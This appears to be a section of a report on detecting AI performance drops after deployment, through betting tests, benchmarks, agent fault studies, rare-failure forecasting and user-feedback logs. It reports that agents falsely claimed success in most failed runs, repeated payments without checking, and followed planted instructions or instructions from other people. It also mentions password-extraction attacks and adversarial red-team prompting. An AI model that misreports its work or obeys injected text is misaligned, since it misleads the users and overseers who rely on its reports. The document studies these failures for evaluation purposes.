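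The average error rate since deployment can hide a recent drop in performance. If a system gets 5% of its first 10,000 answers wrong and 20% after that, its average error rate passes 10% only after another 5,000 answers, even if the operator knows every correct answer. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) instead uses bets to test whether the current risk has exceeded a limit at any step. The test's false-alarm guarantee requires no assumption about how the distribution changes.

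A long period of good performance can also slow down a betting test, because the gambler loses money during it. In the example above, 100 answers with a 5% error rate would typically reduce the $1 to less than a tenth of a cent. The alarm would then take about 226 answers at the 20% error rate, instead of 52. Timans and colleagues reduce this problem by not betting while the measured error rate is below the limit, and by using only recent answers.

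They tested the method on three streams of data, with limits of 10% on both the risk and the false-alarm rate. In one, a detector of unfamiliar images received a growing share of house-number photographs. In another, a classifier of satellite images received pictures from the five years after its training data ended. The third came from a ship's gas turbine whose compressor was wearing out. The table gives the average number of steps from when the risk passed its limit to when the alarm was raised.

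| Stream | 1 label per step | 10 labels per step | 50 labels per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 349 | 176 | 131 |
| Satellite images | 239 | 81 | 52 |
| Ship's turbine | 394 | 318 | 284 |

Using fifty times as many labels made detection only 1.4 to 4.6 times faster. A simple average of recent errors was faster on the house-number stream, taking 77 steps with one label per step, but it exceeded the false-alarm limit for 71% of the detector settings the researchers monitored. The betting test raised no false alarms in these experiments.

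### Adding labels made by a model

Another model can label far more answers than people can, but it makes mistakes. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a few true labels to correct for them. In its simplest form, their estimate is:

risk = (error rate by model labels on unlabelled inputs) + (true error rate − error rate by model labels, both on labelled inputs)

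Suppose a judge model marks 6% of 15,000 answers as wrong. On another 1,000 answers, people mark 10% as wrong and the judge marks 7%. The judge undercounts errors by three percentage points on that sample, so the corrected estimate is 6% + 3% = 9%. This estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, and a good judge makes it less noisy. As data arrive, the researchers also adjust how much weight the judge's labels get.

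This correction requires true labels from a random sample of current inputs. It will be wrong if people label only the conversations that led to complaints.

In the experiments, each step supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled inputs. One task was classifying photographs with increasing visual noise. In the other, a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, answered questions that became harder from step 200.

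| Task | Risk passes the limit | Alarm with true labels only | Alarm with both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy photographs | step 600 | step 800 | step 760 |
| Harder questions | step 280 | step 530 | step 500 |

The model-made labels shortened the delay by 20% on the photographs and 12% on the questions, a modest gain for 15 extra inputs per step. The researchers accepted a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter monitor would take longer. The alarm came sooner with a better labelling model, at about step 450 on average on the question task with GPT-4.1, compared with step 509 with a 3-billion-parameter model. A poor labeller can delay the alarm, because the test has to allow for the combined estimate varying over a wider range than an ordinary error rate.

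### Estimating accuracy with no new labels

If no new labels are available, an operator can reuse the labelled examples from before release. Importance weighting gives each example the weight P_deploy(x)/P_train(x), so inputs that have become more common count for more. On the delivery vans, night photographs rose from 5% to 50% of inputs, so each old night photograph gets a weight of 10 and each daylight one gets 0.53. The weighted accuracy is 0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 70% = 84%, which is correct. The method assumes that the old data include every kind of input now in use and that P(y | x) has not changed. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) note in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that methods of estimating performance without labels commonly make the second assumption.

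Estimating accuracy from a confidence threshold requires the additional assumption that low confidence remains as common as errors. The sign reader was right on 96.6% of its test photographs, so its developers could choose a threshold that its confidence exceeds on 96.6% of them. If its confidence exceeds that threshold on only 84% of photographs from the vans, they estimate the new accuracy at 84%. If the system is as confident at night as by day, the estimate stays at 96.6% even if it makes more errors at night.

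Comparing two models' answers gives a lower bound on their average error rate without any assumption. Whenever the models disagree, at least one must be wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. If they disagree on 18% of inputs, their average error rate is at least 9%.

To estimate the actual error rate, the operator has to assume something about how the models' errors overlap. On yes-or-no questions, two models that err independently at the same rate e disagree on 2e(1 − e) of the inputs. Disagreement of 18% then fits an error rate of either 10% or 90%, and the operator can't tell which from the inputs alone. Models with similar training often make the same mistakes. They then agree more than the formula assumes, and the estimate is too low. *ODP-Bench* found that shortcut features can also make these methods fail.

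Zhang and colleagues also tested a monitor without new labels, which Schirmer and others had designed. It flags answers that look doubtful, for instance because the model is uncertain. By simple counting:

error rate = flagged share − right answers flagged + wrong answers missed

The operator can see what share of answers the monitor flags now, and knows how often it flagged correct answers before release. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives a lower limit on the error rate, provided that false flags have not risen by more than the share of errors the monitor now misses. Checking that condition requires labels. On the noisy photographs, this monitor raised no alarm during the test.

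### Population changes and pipeline faults

A change in the recorded inputs can come from the population or from the software that records it. Leest and colleagues study a music service that predicts which subscribers will cancel. Recorded activity falls when people listen less, and more of them cancel. It also falls when the software fails to match some users to their listening records and enters zeros, but those users are no more likely to cancel.

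Importance weighting assumes that the population has changed. Optimal transport matches new records to old ones and reuses the old labels, which assumes that only the way data are recorded has changed. The researchers simulated both kinds of change and measured the error in the estimated F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of alerts that are right with the share of departures caught.

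| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the activity records became zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well on the change it assumed. It did worse on the other change and on the mixture than a baseline that assumed no change.

One method uses technical records such as failed database lookups and the age of stored data. It first recreates the known faults in old, labelled data, then weights those data to match the current population, using only features that the faults left intact. Running the model on the weighted data gives an estimate of its current performance. Repeating the calculation without one of the faults shows how much repairing it would help.

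When subscriber records had missing data, estimates of accuracy were off by an average of 3.0 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for importance weighting and 13.5 for assuming no change. In a twelve-week illustration with five faults, a failed lookup affected many records in week 6, but fixing it would have helped little. Correcting the payment categories would have helped most that week. In week 12, updating old activity data would have lowered the F1 score.

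The method also missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of users who left nearly doubled from the week before. The researchers didn't establish why it happened, but their weights can't reproduce a change in how users with the same recorded features behave. The researchers introduced the faults themselves and, in the main experiments, assumed that the operator had identified every one. Estimates were worse, but still useful, when some faults were unidentified.

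### Certificates that stop being valid

Some systems that abstain when unsure come with a certificate, a statistical guarantee that, for example, at least 90% of their answers are right. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate how many labelled answers a certificate requires. If the true error rate is 5%, 179 labelled answers give an 80% chance of obtaining a certificate for one group of users. Certifying fifty groups together takes 450 labelled answers per group, or 13,407 per group if the true error rate is 9%.

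A certificate holds only for the distribution that supplied its labels. The researchers tested the effect of a shift on models that sort users' requests into categories. They first created a label shift by raising the share of requests that fit no category to 30%. Accuracy on the requests the system answered fell to 75.3%, below the 90% target. Reweighting the old labels with the exact new frequencies raised accuracy to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. With estimated frequencies, it answered 68.7% of requests, but its accuracy on them was 86.7%, still below the target.

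The next experiment created a concept shift by turning a share of confident, correct answers into errors without changing the inputs. Reweighting can't help here because it relies on a change in the inputs. When the share was 5%, new labels restored the proportion of right answers to 91.3%, and the system answered 51.7% of requests. When the share was 10%, the system could not obtain a certificate and abstained on every request.

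A monitor that labelled 5% of traffic was also slow, detecting a 2.5% concept shift within 2,000 probes in only 11.3% of cases. If each probe is one request, the monitor had about 100 labels, and the shift would add only two or three errors among them, which is hard to distinguish from chance. The monitor also divided its false-alarm allowance among 40 checkpoints and two signals, which made it less sensitive. A betting test would use the evidence better, but even with the best choice of λ, it would need about 400 labels to detect an error rate of 7.5% when the limit is 5% and δ is 10%.

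### Harm before the alarm

Small shifts can do more damage than large ones because they take much longer to detect. The table shows results for the betting test with an error-rate limit of 10%, a false-alarm limit of 10% and the best λ for each error rate, assuming the operator labels one answer in a hundred. Extra errors are those beyond what a 10% error rate would produce.

| New error rate | Labelled answers before the alarm | Extra errors among all users |
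|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52 | 520 |
| 15% | 188 | 940 |
| 12% | 1,095 | 2,190 |
| 11% | 4,265 | 4,265 |

Halving the excess over the limit roughly quadruples the detection delay, so the total harm about doubles. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also derives an expected delay that is longer for smaller rises in risk.

In the earlier worked example, unfamiliar questions raised an assistant's failure rate from 1% to 1.45%, and each day an employee read 200 of its 100,000 conversations. A betting test with a limit of 1% would need about 2,600 of the read conversations to raise an alarm. That would take 13 days, and the assistant would make about 5,800 extra failures in that time, compared with 27,000 if nobody noticed for 60 days. If the operator set the limit at 1.2% to avoid alarms about trivial changes, the test would need 9,300 conversations, which would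 take 47 days and allow 21,000 extra failures.

Reading 400 conversations a day would halve that delay and, at $2 per conversation, cost another $400 a day. At the earlier average of $12.70 per failure, it would save about $133,000 each time such a shift occurs, so it would pay for itself if one occurs at least once every 11 months. These figures are based on the employee recognising every failure in the transcript, but employees often miss failures when the user gives no sign of them.

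Late labels increase the harm no matter which test the operator uses. The music service had to wait 37 days to learn who had left. If the assistant's labels took as long, it would produce 16,650 extra failures before the monitor received the first label from after the shift.

Operators can reasonably wait for statistical evidence only when each failure does little harm. If driverless cars are operating near road workers, the operator has to act long before a test could show that the error rate has risen.

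## How can such failures be found before release?

When a single failure can kill someone, developers need to find the problem before release. An ordinary held-out test set covers only the training distribution, so developers also test systems on data chosen to differ from it.

### Holding out sites, groups and periods

Testers can hold out all the data from one site, such as one hospital in the Camelyon17 tumour slides, and test the system on it. The scanners, staining and patients there all differ from those in the training data, so testers don't need to know beforehand which difference matters. However, they can't tell from a poor result which difference caused it, and they can't assume that a good result would hold at other hospitals.

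Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, made this design a standard benchmark with ten collections of data. The table shows five of them.

| Task | What was new or singled out in the test | Comparison accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find tumours in tissue slides | A new hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Classify land use from satellite images | Later years, worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
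| Complete computer code | New code repositories | 75.4% | 67.9% |
| Predict star ratings from reviews | New reviewers, 10th percentile | 71.9% | 53.8% |
| Detect toxic comments | Worst demographic group | 92.2% | 56.0% |

A lower score doesn't prove that unfamiliarity caused the fall, because the new data may be harder. For the satellite images, Koh and colleagues trained a second model on a mixture that included the later years, then scored both models on later images. This rules out difficulty as the explanation. For tumours and code, the comparison scores come from held-back examples from the training hospitals and repositories, which is a weaker control. For reviews and comments, the comparison scores are averages over everyone, so part of the gap would exist even without unfamiliar inputs.

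Koh and colleagues also chose datasets in which performance fell substantially. They left out others in which it did not, such as street scenes from new locations and Yelp reviews by new users. WILDS therefore shows that ordinary shifts can reduce performance substantially, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

Some of these collections are still difficult. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026), one method of adapting a large image model gave strong results on familiar wildlife and satellite images but smaller gains on unfamiliar ones. *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) says that models of patient records perform worse so consistently when moved between institutions that some studies no longer accept testing at one site as adequate.

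Newer benchmarks apply the same design to tables of data. Nguyen and colleagues separate emergency hospital admissions from planned ones, and economic records before the collapse of Lehman Brothers in September 2008 from those after it. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found the largest drops in performance on childhood lead data split by socioeconomic group, and the smallest on voting data split by region. Models pretrained on real data scored highest on both familiar and unfamiliar records, but also had the largest average drop between the two. A developer who chose the type of model with the smallest drop would therefore have rejected the highest-scoring models.

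### Changing the inputs on purpose

A controlled change alters one thing and leaves the right answer the same, so testers know what caused any loss. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models this way on research tasks and simulated customer service. They reworded each task five times, renamed and reordered the data that tools return, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. Their robustness score is:

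min(accuracy after the change / original accuracy, 1)

An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. Most models scored close to 1 for tool faults and changed formats, but their scores for rewording varied widely. Writing "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription" may therefore lower an agent's accuracy more than a broken tool does.

The researchers point out that their changes cover only some of those that agents meet in practice. Models that are robust to artificial changes aren't always robust to natural ones. Koh and colleagues cite image models that handled added noise but not photographs from another collection. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) combines changes by repeating each task at three levels of rewording, with and without tool faults.

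### Simulated use

Developers can test a system on whole simulated conversations before any customer uses it. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank screens AI customer-service agents this way. Running 100 simulated conversations takes less than ten minutes. The screening caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. Some tools in the simulation return invented responses, so it can't reveal every fault in the real tools. Nubank still relies on live evaluation to decide what to deploy.

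Another approach is to replay real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) takes the opening turns of recent conversations with a deployed model and has the new model write the next response. It looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, estimates how common each is, and checks the estimates after release. The prompts are realistic because they come from real users. But those users were responding to the old model, and the replay can't include requests that people will make only once they learn what the new model can do.

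### Faults and hazards around an agent

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, based their test faults on real incident reports. They classified 57,240 discussion threads from public software projects that supply tools to agents, and about 14,800 described failures. They then reproduced the mix of failures while agents worked on 25 tasks. The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. A model with 120 billion parameters lost at least as large a share of its score as one with 20 billion.

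This seems to contradict the near-perfect fault scores that Rabanser and colleagues found, but the two studies used different models and different faults. In Iannillo and colleagues' mix, 91% of the faults were permanent, meaning they affected every later matching call. Retrying doesn't help with such faults, and some tasks may become impossible. The researchers call their mix a stress profile because persistent faults are easier to reproduce and so are overrepresented in public reports. Their result is therefore not an estimate of losses in ordinary use.

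Other people's messages can also mislead an agent whose tools work properly. Lia and Dipta (2026) measured both kinds of problem in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, using 618 tasks from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They ran 16 models on each task with no added hazard, with one hazard at a time, and with all the hazards that suited the task. The instruction and the correct result stayed the same, so any systematic fall in the pass rate came from the hazards.

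| Hazard | Example | Passes lost |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction from someone else | A contact emails a different password from the one the user chose | 42.2% |
| Unclear failure | A tool reports an error without saying whether the action took effect | 21.8% |
| Request outside the task | A message calls for a change in an app the task doesn't involve | 19.3% |
| Planted text | A record contains an instruction for whoever reads it | 9.7% |

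When all the hazards were present together, the average pass rate fell from 69.5% to 31.3%. Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 96.6% to 56.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash from 92.4% to 27.5%. GPT-6 Astra rose from fifth place to first, with a pass rate of 72.5% under the hazards. A buyer who chose the top model on the clean tasks would therefore have missed the one that handled the hazards best.

Lia and Dipta emphasise that the strongest models lost the most. The five best fell by 46.7 points and the five weakest by 24.5, but the weakest had fewer passes to lose. The best lost 50% of their original passes and the weakest lost 56%, so the stronger models weren't proportionally more fragile.

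The ordinary pass check also missed many failures because it tests only whether the task ended in the right state. Lia and Dipta therefore added a second grader that looked for seven kinds of misconduct and error. When a tool failed in an unclear way, agents mishandled the failure in up to 49.7% of runs, although the pass rate fell by only 13 points. The agents usually repeated the action without checking whether it had already worked. In 41% of the mishandled cases the action took effect twice, and in 51% the app refused the repeat. Only the app's refusal protected the user in the refused cases, and another app might have taken a second payment.

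Agents also falsely claimed success in 81% of failed runs without hazards and in 88% of failed runs with all the hazards.

Testing one hazard at a time would have missed some of these problems. Up to 19% of the failures that the second grader found with all the hazards present appeared in none of the matching single-hazard runs. But the size of each loss depends on how the researchers built the hazard. Planted text reduced passes by 3.6% in an email and by 24.3% in a text message. The study doesn't measure how often such hazards occur. If 2% of 100,000 daily tasks contained all of them, a 38.2-point loss on those tasks would add about 760 failures a day.

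### What a test without failures proves

Suppose a system completes 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. For n trials:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. With 3,000 trials the bound is 0.1%, so a system used a million times a day could still fail 1,000 times a day.

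| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures a day allowed at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The bound holds only if use resembles the test. If the test left out cases that make up 5% of use, the trials place no limit on failures in those cases. The system could fail on all of them, so the overall bound would rise from 0.1% to about 5.1%, or 51,000 failures a day.

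Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a clean result, meaning a test that finds no harmful responses, provides about a system's harm rate. With 520 prompts, a clean result is about 14 times as likely if the harm rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at a rate of 0.05% as at 0.1%. Kaur audited eight sets of safety tests and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

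Testers can look for rare failures more efficiently with adversarial prompts, designed to provoke bad behaviour. In Kaur's example, a method succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. One unsuccessful attempt then provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean results from ordinary prompts at the 0.1% rate. A method that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models provides no such evidence. Adversarial testing can show that a failure is possible, but its success rate doesn't measure how often ordinary users will encounter it.

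### Repeating the same prompt

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. If it fails on a prompt 1% of the time, three answers have about a 3% chance of including at least one failure, and 100 answers have about a 63% chance.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, February 2026) tested four models on the same 90 prompts from 18 categories of risk, and compared the results from three answers per prompt with those from 100. With three answers, average safety scores ranged from about 0.77 to 0.99. With 100, every model failed at least once on more of the prompts, and failures appeared in many more categories.

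The results also depended on what counted as a failure. The table gives the rates for two of the models as incidents per 100,000 answers.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5,361 | 1,262 |
| Also failures to refuse | 19,504 | 1,715 |
| Also incoherent answers | 19,504 | 7,821 |

These figures would apply to 100,000 requests like the test prompts, which concerned safety and security risks. They aren't rates for ordinary traffic. Each model's 9,000 answers also cover only 90 prompts, so we can't apply the rule of three as if they were 9,000 independent samples of what users ask. Broadwater adds that even repeated answers to one prompt may be correlated, for instance because of a temporary server condition.

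### Forecasting rare behaviour

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use near-failures in a small test to predict the worst cases in a larger deployment:

1. For each test prompt, estimate p, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit the line ln(1/n) = aψ + b, where one prompt in n has a score of at least ψ.
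4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

Suppose the worst prompt in 100 produces the behaviour with probability p = 0.01%, and the worst in 1,000 with p = 0.1%. −ln p then falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If the trend is a straight line on log-log axes, −ln p falls by another quarter each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The forecast probability is then about 0.6% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 2% for the worst in 100,000, even though the test may not have produced a single failure.

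When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. They tested deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test set, but always drew the test and deployment prompts from the same distribution.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, May 2026) shows why that condition matters. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to toxic prompts from real users and forecast the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts for the worst prompts were too low for all eleven models. One reason such forecasts fail is that a rare kind of prompt may be missing from the small test but present in the larger deployment, so the line describes only the common kinds.

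Another experiment used deliberately mismatched test and deployment prompts in a game where a model must keep a password secret. The test prompts came only from the mildest family of attempts to extract the password, and the deployment prompts came from the other families. With this mismatch, the forecast's squared error, measured on a logarithmic scale, rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Training the model to make its worst failures more predictable reduced the error by a factor of about 59, even with the mismatch. But the training needed examples from the deployment distribution, which developers may not have before release.

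### Can testers list the changes in advance?

Looking for failures before release makes sense because many of them repeat. Iannillo and colleagues could take their faults from the thousands that software developers had already reported, 71% of which were plain error messages. Hospitals know they will replace scanners, and lenders know interest rates will change. Koh and colleagues worked with experts in each field to choose realistic splits between training and test data. Holding out all the data from one site also tests for differences that nobody has listed.

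But all these tests draw on past experience. Jones and colleagues note that people may use a more capable model in new settings, and that adversaries may adapt to it. The number of combinations also grows quickly, and twenty possible changes make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights in San Francisco, but not for the number of requests that thousands of them would cause. Testing known changes is worthwhile, but it can't show that nothing else will go wrong, and it doesn't provide the frequencies needed to calculate expected harm.

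Staged release uses real traffic to fill some of these gaps. The operator gives the system to a small share of users, checks what happens, and expands access if the results are good. Suppose an assistant will handle 100,000 conversations a day and has an unknown fault that harms the user in one conversation out of 10,000. If the operator needs a week to notice and repair the fault, a full release harms about 70 people in that time, compared with an average of 0.7 for a release to 1% of users.

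The objection to testing on live traffic is that users suffer the failures it finds. By the rule of three, to have a 95% chance of including at least one case of a failure, a release must be large enough to include three on average, however rare the failure is. For the assistant, whose failure occurs about once in 10,000 conversations, that means 30,000 conversations, or 30 days at 1% of traffic. Three failures are acceptable if each only wastes a conversation, but not if each kills someone. The failures may also harm people who never agreed to take part, such as a patient whose ambulance is blocked by a stalled car.

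Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations require minimum consistency and safety scores before moving an agent from a sandboxed pilot to production, with stricter requirements for agents that act without human review. Having a person approve each action during the first stage also reduces harm, but it takes staff time and the reviewer may miss mistakes.

A small release can also miss failures. Volunteers may be more skilled or patient than later users, so the operator should choose participants at random where possible. Ten cars that need help at once won't create the queue that a thousand would. A month-long trial can miss a change that happens once a year. The operator also has to recognise the failures that occur, even when users don't complain.

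## Why do logs miss much of what users experience?

A staged release protects people only if the operator notices the failures it produces. Most operators look for failures in the logs, which rarely show what happened after the user closed the window. As a result, a user who got a bad answer often leaves the same record as one who got a good answer.

### Users who leave without complaining

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot how long cooked rice keeps, gets a wrong answer and leaves. If the answer had been right, the log would probably look the same, with one question, one answer and nothing after it.

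Potts and Sudhof tried to count such failures in WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations. Potts and Sudhof removed immediate refusals and conversations tagged as adversarial or explicit, then drew 100,000 English conversations at random. They used Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model than the ones in the conversations, to judge whether each conversation contained a failure and whether the user had reacted to it.

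| Verdict | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | 37,443 | |
| Invisible failure (no reaction from the user) | 49,368 | 79% |
| Mixed (the user reacted to some problems and not others) | 5,557 | 9% |
| Visible failure | 7,632 | 12% |

A monitor that looked only for complaints and corrections would have flagged at most 21% of the 62,557 failures. In the most common pattern, the conversation ended with the user's need unmet. In others, the chatbot gave a plausible answer to a different question, or a confident wrong answer that the user accepted. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can run the code and see it break. An operator who relies on complaints therefore learns most about subjects where mistakes are easy to spot.

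These figures need some caution because in 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message, and nobody can complain about an answer without sending a second. Among longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. One-turn conversations must account for more than 60% of the 49,368 invisible failures, although Potts and Sudhof write that they don't account for most of them. Only about 37,000 conversations had more than one turn, and even if all of those had failed, half of them would make only 18,500 invisible failures.

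In a one-turn conversation, calling a failure "invisible" means only that the user didn't write again. Some users will have noticed the mistake and gone elsewhere, while others will have believed the answer. The operator misses the failure in both cases, but the users who believed the answer are in more danger.

It is also uncertain how many of the 62,557 were really failures. Three AI models first tagged every turn with signals such as "factual error" or "user expresses frustration". Two AI annotators then classified each conversation from a short report of those tags, without seeing the conversation. They agreed on 94% of verdicts, with a Cohen's κ of 0.84 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). When they worked from the transcripts instead, κ was 0.62. Both annotators had read the same report, so the 0.84 measures how similarly they interpreted the tags. Agreement on the tags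 themselves was lower, with a κ of 0.49 for "factual error" and 0.20 for the tag that marks an unstated assumption.

Nobody asked the users what they had wanted. Someone who needed only a rough idea may have been happy with an answer that the annotator judged incomplete. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. In the study, people said which parts of personalised research reports they liked, and four AI judges tried to predict their answers from the same background material. The judges did no better than a rule that always guesses the more common answer. The task was different from the annotator's, but both required judging someone else's satisfaction without asking them.

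Potts and Sudhof also checked whether the pattern holds for newer models. They had four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 itself, write new answers to 2,000 one-turn prompts. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10%, and the vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible. Those failures were almost certain to be invisible, because no user saw the new answers or could react to them. The fall in the failure rate is more informative, although Opus 4.6 was now judging its own answers and those of similar models, and may have missed mistakes that it would make itself.

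The study is good evidence that complaints reveal only a minority of the failures an outside reader would find, but much weaker evidence for any exact share, particularly for current models in long conversations.

### Ratings from a few users

Many products ask for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but few people respond. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google's developers use. The 372 developers in the sample took about 36,000 turns and rated about 200 of them, or 0.6%.

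A small sample of ratings would be tolerable if it were random, but well-served and badly served users may respond at different rates. Suppose an assistant serves 7,000 users well and 3,000 badly. If 2% of the well-served users and 0.5% of the others leave a rating that reflects how they were served, the operator receives 140 thumbs up and 15 thumbs down, or 90% approval. If the response rates are reversed, it receives 35 thumbs up and 60 thumbs down, or 37% approval. The true figure is 70% in both cases, and collecting ratings for longer at the same response rates would reduce random variation without correcting the bias.

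To find more signals, Nam and colleagues had a language model judge the mood of each message that followed an answer. It labeled about 8% of all turns positive or negative, mostly negative, and its labels matched human readers' labels 75% of the time. Conversations with a negative mood lasted about ten turns, compared with four for neutral ones. An operator who treats long conversations as a sign of engagement would therefore count some users' struggles as success. Developers who later stopped using the assistant had been somewhat more negative, but the correlation was weak, at 0.15.

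A logged reaction can also be easy to predict and still measure the wrong thing. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model that predicts how often users will give a chatbot's answers a "Love" reaction. Over ten updates of the chatbot, the model's predictions correlated with the real rate at 0.95, but the paper warns that, used alone, the model would give too much weight to a positive tone.

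### Silence counted as success

Companies that sell AI agents for customer service usually report a resolution rate, the share of conversations in which the agent solved the problem. Several of them count a conversation as resolved if the customer stops replying. SparrowDesk, a small provider, records and charges for an "assumed resolution" if the customer writes nothing for 24 hours after the agent's last message. If the customer gave up and telephoned the company instead, the conversation would still count as resolved.

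Intercom's *Autonomous Resolution* similarly defines a "soft" resolution as one where the customer leaves without asking for more help. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a customer forum thread about Intercom's agent, Intercom staff explain that the company bills a conversation as resolved when the user gets an answer and doesn't ask for anything further.

Counting a customer's silence as success overstates how often the advice worked, because some dissatisfied customers also stay silent. The size of the error depends on how many do, which can't be calculated from the resolution rate. But a provider that counted only confirmed successes would report far too few, since most satisfied customers don't write back.

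How a company defines a resolution can affect its reported resolution rate more than any improvement in the agent. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) distinguishes "contained" resolutions, in which the agent handles a request without human involvement or follow-up, from "verified" ones, in which further signals confirm that the outcome was complete and satisfactory. The company's headline rate counted only verified resolutions until 18 May 2026 and now counts both. If 40 conversations in 100 are verified and another 20 are contained, the rate rises from 40% to 60% without any change for customers.

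Zendesk told its clients to expect the rise, reports the two kinds separately and charges only for verified ones. It is also applying the new definitions to conversations up to two years old, so the trend on its dashboard should stay consistent. But a manager who compares the new percentage with a report saved last year would still see an apparent improvement that came only from the change in definitions.

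Some providers add an automatic check. Under an earlier rule, Zendesk counted a conversation as resolved after 72 hours of inactivity if an AI evaluation found the reply relevant. Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* requires a complete answer and a verdict of "resolved" from a language model judge. These checks should exclude obviously irrelevant replies, but a relevant reply can still be wrong, and a model that reads only the conversation can't confirm whether a promised refund arrived.

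### Failures that pass automatic checks

Operators also monitor the software around a model, using tests that confirm each part is running. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant that failed despite 4,286 such tests and 827 further checks. The assistant runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends its owner messages and summaries. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something was broken while every automatic indicator looked normal. The incidents went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days, and a person discovered about 70% of them by reading the assistant's output.

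In one incident, a logging bug saved an error page where a job expected news. The language model turned the error messages into a fluent analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, and the assistant delivered it as a routine digest. Ordinary software given the same page would probably have crashed or printed gibberish, which the owner would have noticed. Wu also found 67 checks that had been running empty commands for months and so could never have raised an alarm.

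In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) looked at 36 incidents from court documents, regulatory filings and other public sources, and classed 19 (53%) as silent. In one of the 36, an Air Canada chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare after his trip. The airline had no such policy, and a tribunal held it liable.

We can't estimate how common silent failures are from either study. Wu included only silent incidents, all from one system, and classified them with the help of an AI collaborator that had also helped build the system. Bajaj included only incidents serious enough to reach the public record. Even if those 36 incidents were a random sample, the 95% range for the share that were silent would be about 37% to 68%. A second person checked the type of failure in 20 of them, but not whether they were silent. The collection also includes the British Post Office's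 Horizon accounting system, which dates from 1999 and isn't a learned system.

"Silent" also has a different meaning here. Bajaj calls an incident silent if no alarm went off, even if a user's complaint exposed it, whereas Potts and Sudhof would count that failure as visible. The two percentages therefore can't be compared. Neither collection includes failures that nobody has discovered yet.

### Harm that appears later

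A rating records what the user thinks when they give it, which may be before they see how the response works out. For example, someone who asks for help with a message to an estranged brother may rate the draft highly, then send it and find that it upsets him.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of delay at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million Claude conversations for three risks: that the user would end up with false beliefs, hand over moral judgements to the AI, or let it make personal decisions. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

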